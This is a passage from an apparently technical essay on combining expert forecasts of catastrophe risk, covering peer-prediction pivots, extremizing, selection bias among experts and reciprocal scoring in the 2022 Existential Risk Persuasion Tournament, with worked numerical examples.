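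Catastrophe forecasts differ from these tasks in several ways. The coin participants knew exactly which flips everyone had seen, and the experimenters assigned the private flips, so nobody joined the crowd because of what their flips had shown. The probabilities were also less extreme. Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most with coins that were nearly fair and least with coins that almost always landed the same way. Both the forecasts and the peer predictions were biased towards 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. A similar bias would weaken the method for a catastrophe whose probability is a few percent or less.

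The result also depends on whether pivoting is done in percentages or log-odds. If experts average 2% and their peer predictions average 5%, the neutral pivot in percentages is −4%. Rilling moved impossible values like this to the nearest possible one, which here would be a risk of zero. In log-odds, the same answers give about 0.3%. A survey meant for pivoting should therefore ask for peer predictions that can be converted directly to log-odds, such as predictions of the median.

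### Extremizing

The full pivot can also be written as

s + (f − s)/w

In this form, it multiplies the average's distance from the shared signal by 1/w and uses the peer predictions only to find s. Forecasters have long done something similar without peer predictions by averaging a group's probabilities and then extremizing the average, or moving it further from the starting probability.

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) explains why averaging experts' estimates requires separating their shared information from their private information. Suppose one doctor looks only at a patient's scan and another only at the blood test, and each finds a 90% chance that the patient is healthy. Any average of their estimates, such as the mean or median, is 90%, but a doctor who saw both results would be more confident. If 70% of such patients are healthy and the two tests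 err independently, the chance that this patient is healthy is 97%.

The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one coin, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each correctly puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the combined answer is still 2/3, but if they saw separate flips, it is 4/5. Both forecasts are 2/3 in either case, so we can't tell from them alone which answer is right.

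Their partial-information framework generalises this. It treats everything that could be known about an event as a pool of information. Each forecaster uses part of the pool and interprets it correctly, and forecasters disagree because they use different parts. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and two forecasters each use a fifth of the pool and estimate 30%. Under this model, the best combined forecast is 30% if they used the same fifth, about 23% if half of each forecaster's information overlapped with the other's, and about 11% if none did. Part of the adjustment is the earlier formula for the effective number of estimates, with ρ replaced by the proportion of one forecaster's information that the other also has.

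Satopää and colleagues therefore suggest simply averaging the forecasts of close collaborators and extremizing more when people have studied separate sources. The pivot is compatible with this advice, even though its multiplier 1/w is largest when private evidence is scarce, because the distance it multiplies, f − s, shrinks as private evidence does. With no private evidence, f, g and s coincide and the distance is zero.

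The pivot's advocates and Satopää also disagree about what is wrong with averaging. Palley and Soll say the average gives shared information too much weight. Satopää calls this "not an entirely accurate explanation" and argues that the average represents shared information correctly but private information too weakly. Which description fits depends on the kind of evidence. If three researchers each measure the same quantity, their measurements should be averaged, and in an average, more weight on shared information always means less on private information. If each researcher has discovered a separate fact, the facts should be added together. Averaging then counts the shared evidence correctly but gives each researcher's fact only a third of the weight it should have. Catastrophe estimates draw on both kinds of evidence, since a hunch about an argument's strength resembles a measurement, while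 an unpublished experiment is a separate fact.

For catastrophe estimates, even the direction in which to extremize is uncertain, because it depends on where the experts started, as it did for the three researchers who all said 13.6%. Peer predictions would help, because g lies on the same side of f as the shared signal does. In the example with θ = −3, g is above f, so the correction lowers the estimate.

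### Pivoting a selected crowd

The full pivot recovers the average of the private signals, which equals θ only if the crowd is unselected. If people join a field because their private evidence alarmed them, the signals average θ + b, where b is positive.

The plain mean contains only part of this excess, because experts give their private signals a weight of w. The mean becomes

f = (1 − w)s + w(θ + b)

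so its selection bias is wb, which is the σλ of earlier sections. What the pivot does with it depends on how experts predict each other.

Suppose first that the experts ignore selection. Each expert still expects the others' private signals to average f_i, so the formula for g doesn't change, and the full pivot returns the average private signal, θ + b. This removes the shared error but raises the selection bias from wb to b, because the pivot multiplies the distance from s by 1/w, and that distance includes wb.

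Now suppose experts know that their colleagues' private evidence tends to be alarming, and know the size of this bias, b. Each expert adds b to the signals they expect others to have, which raises g by wb. The full pivot then falls by b, to θ.

In this model, experts are right to correct for selection in their colleagues but not in themselves. A researcher who joined because of an alarming result has already counted that result in their estimate and learns nothing more from having joined. But they haven't seen their colleagues' results, so they have to infer from the entry rule that those results were probably alarming too.

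Take s = −1.5, θ = −3 and w = 0.4 as before, and let b = 1. The plain mean is −1.7, or 15.4%.

| | Experts ignore selection | Experts allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| Average peer prediction | −1.58 (17.1%) | −1.18 (23.5%) |
| Minimal pivot | −1.82 (13.9%) | −2.22 (9.8%) |
| Neutral pivot | −1.94 (12.6%) | −2.74 (6.1%) |
| Full pivot | −2.00 (11.9%) | −3.00 (4.7%) |

The full pivot improves the estimate even if experts ignore selection. The plain mean is 1.3 units too high, of which 0.9 is shared error and 0.4 is selection bias. The pivot removes the shared error but increases the selection bias to 1.0, so the pivoted estimate is 1.0 too high. When s is too high and the selection bias is also upwards, the pivot reduces the total error as long as s − θ is larger than b.

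If the shared error and the selection bias run in opposite directions, the pivot can make the estimate worse. Suppose the shared evidence is too reassuring and s is −4.5. The plain mean is then −3.5, or 2.9%, which is only half a unit too low because the worried entrants offset nearly half of the shared error. The full pivot removes the shared error but leaves the selection bias, so it again gives −2.0, or 11.9%, which is one unit too high.

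An analyst who pivots first and then corrects for selection must subtract σλ/w instead of σλ, because the pivot enlarges the bias. In the table's example, that means subtracting 1.0 from −2.0 to get −3.0. But if the experts had already allowed for selection in their peer predictions, the same subtraction would give −4.0, or 1.8%, so the analyst has to know how the experts were reasoning. If they had allowed for only half of b, the full pivot would give −2.5, or 7.6%.

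The selection-aware pivot also requires b to be roughly the same for every θ. This holds if the field takes a fixed share of applicants, such as the most worried tenth. If people join whenever their estimate passes a fixed threshold, b is smaller when θ is high, because people then need less alarming evidence to join. The experts believe that θ is about −1.7, so they expect the b for that value, not the true b. If b falls by half a unit for each unit that θ rises, they expect 0.35 instead of 1. The full pivot is then −2.35, or 8.7%, which is better than the plain mean but almost twice the benchmark.

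### Predictions of each other in the 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants answering questions about years after 2030 gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. The organisers rewarded accurate predictions of others' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends the method for subjects that are hard to score objectively, such as long-range scenarios. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to agree on.

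In the shared-signal model, paying experts only to predict each other would push their answers toward the shared evidence alone, with all its errors. In the unselected example, experts who predict the others' own estimates average −1.74, instead of −2.1. If they know that the others are also predicting each other, the average moves to −1.60, and with further rounds of such reasoning it approaches s, at −1.5, or 18%. Asking for people's own forecasts separately, as the tournament did, at least keeps the private evidence in the data.

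The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants with better reciprocal scores, meaning they more accurately predicted others' forecasts, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole.

In the model, an expert's peer prediction is exactly right when (1 − w)s + w·f_i equals f. Solving for f_i gives the full pivot, so an expert who predicts the average correctly has an estimate equal to the full pivot. In the unselected example, the expert who correctly predicts the average of −2.1 has an estimate of −3.0. If the people who predict others best give lower estimates than the rest, the pivot should also move the average down.

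Other explanations are at least as plausible. People often predict others by starting from their own views. If the typical estimate is 1%, someone who says 40% and expects similar answers from others will miss by 39 percentage points, while someone at the low end who does the same can miss by at most one. When errors are measured in percentage points, high estimates would therefore go with poor scores whatever the truth about AI. This doesn't easily explain why the best predictors among superforecasters gave estimates well below their own group's median, though general scepticism might. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters outscored experts because they predicted other superforecasters better, and many of them had already spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

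The tournament's data could support a direct test. An analyst would average f_i − g_i in log-odds separately for experts and superforecasters, using each group's predictions of its own members. The reciprocal scores don't supply this average because they measure the size of each prediction's error but not its direction. Answers given before participants read their teammates' forecasts would be best, since participants who have seen those forecasts no longer have to infer them from shared information.

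The participants were also a selected group, the experts probably more so. According to a commenter on the Institute's announcement who quotes the report, about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Another commenter says that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. If so, b is larger for the experts, and pivoting each group separately could widen the gap between the groups.

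A survey could test whether experts allow for selection by asking them for two peer predictions, one about people in their field and one about people who have read the same arguments but work elsewhere. In the example with b = 1, experts who allow for selection would give −1.18 and −1.58. The difference of 0.4 is their estimate of the selection bias, wb. Experts in the tournament did predict two groups, but superforecasters are a poor substitute for outsiders who have read the same arguments, because they differ from AI experts in both temperament and what they have read.

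### What experts and analysts would have to know

The pivot relies on experts knowing which of their evidence is shared. Rilling accepts that real judges can't be expected to separate shared from private evidence perfectly. People who overestimate how many others share their private reasons will give peer predictions too close to their own estimates. In the unselected example, if each expert moves their peer prediction halfway towards their own estimate, the gap between f and g shrinks from −0.36 to −0.18, and the full pivot gives 7.2% instead of 4.7%.

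Peker's experiments offer some evidence that people can reason in the way the pivot requires. Participants predicted coin flips after seeing both shared and private flips, and he paid them for the accuracy of their group's average instead of their own forecast. One study made the problem very obvious by filling the rest of each group with computer agents that used only the shared flips. On average, participants moved their forecasts towards their private flips, as they should if they expected the group's average to overweight the shared ones. In theory, with ten experts and w = 0.4, each should raise the weight on their private signal from 40% to 87%, and a plain average then needs no correction. But paying the rewards requires knowing the outcome, so this scheme can't be used for catastrophe, and the extra weight on private signals would again enlarge any selection bias.

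A harder problem in AI safety is that surveys have already published the field's averages. If every expert has seen the last survey and repeats its result as their peer prediction, g is close to f and the pivot changes little. The shared error is as large as before, but experts can look up their colleagues' views instead of inferring them from shared information. Asking a new question, or asking about a group that nobody has surveyed, would reduce this problem.

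The analyst also has to know or guess w. Since w equals 1 − ρ in the model, the error correlations of 0.39 and 0.9 from other fields imply values of 0.61 and 0.1 for w. With f at −2.1 and f − g at −0.36, a full pivot gives 6.4% for the first value and 0.3% for the second. The survey answers could narrow this range. An expert's peer prediction is (1 − w)s + w·f_i, so a line fitted to g_i against f_i should have a slope of w. But experts who move their peer predictions halfway towards their own estimates would produce a slope of 0.7 instead of 0.4, and an analyst who trusted that slope would arrive at 8.7%.

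Some methods avoid estimating w. Peker's "surprising overshoot" procedure, as Rilling describes it, counts the experts whose peer predictions are higher than the actual average. If 70% of the predictions are too high, the procedure returns the estimate at the 30th percentile. This procedure had the lowest error in four of the twelve experiments, and the neutral pivot had the lowest in the other eight. Because it always returns a value within the range of the experts' estimates, it cannot recover θ if θ lies below all of them.

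None of these methods removes an error shared across the private evidence. Suppose researchers at several laboratories run unpublished tests with the same design fault, which makes models look more dangerous than they are, so the private signals average θ + 0.5. The full pivot keeps the whole 0.5 error, while the plain mean would keep only 0.2. Rilling's guarantee doesn't cover this case. It resembles the coin experiments in which some people all saw the same extra flips, where the neutral pivot's 8% improvement could have been due to chance.
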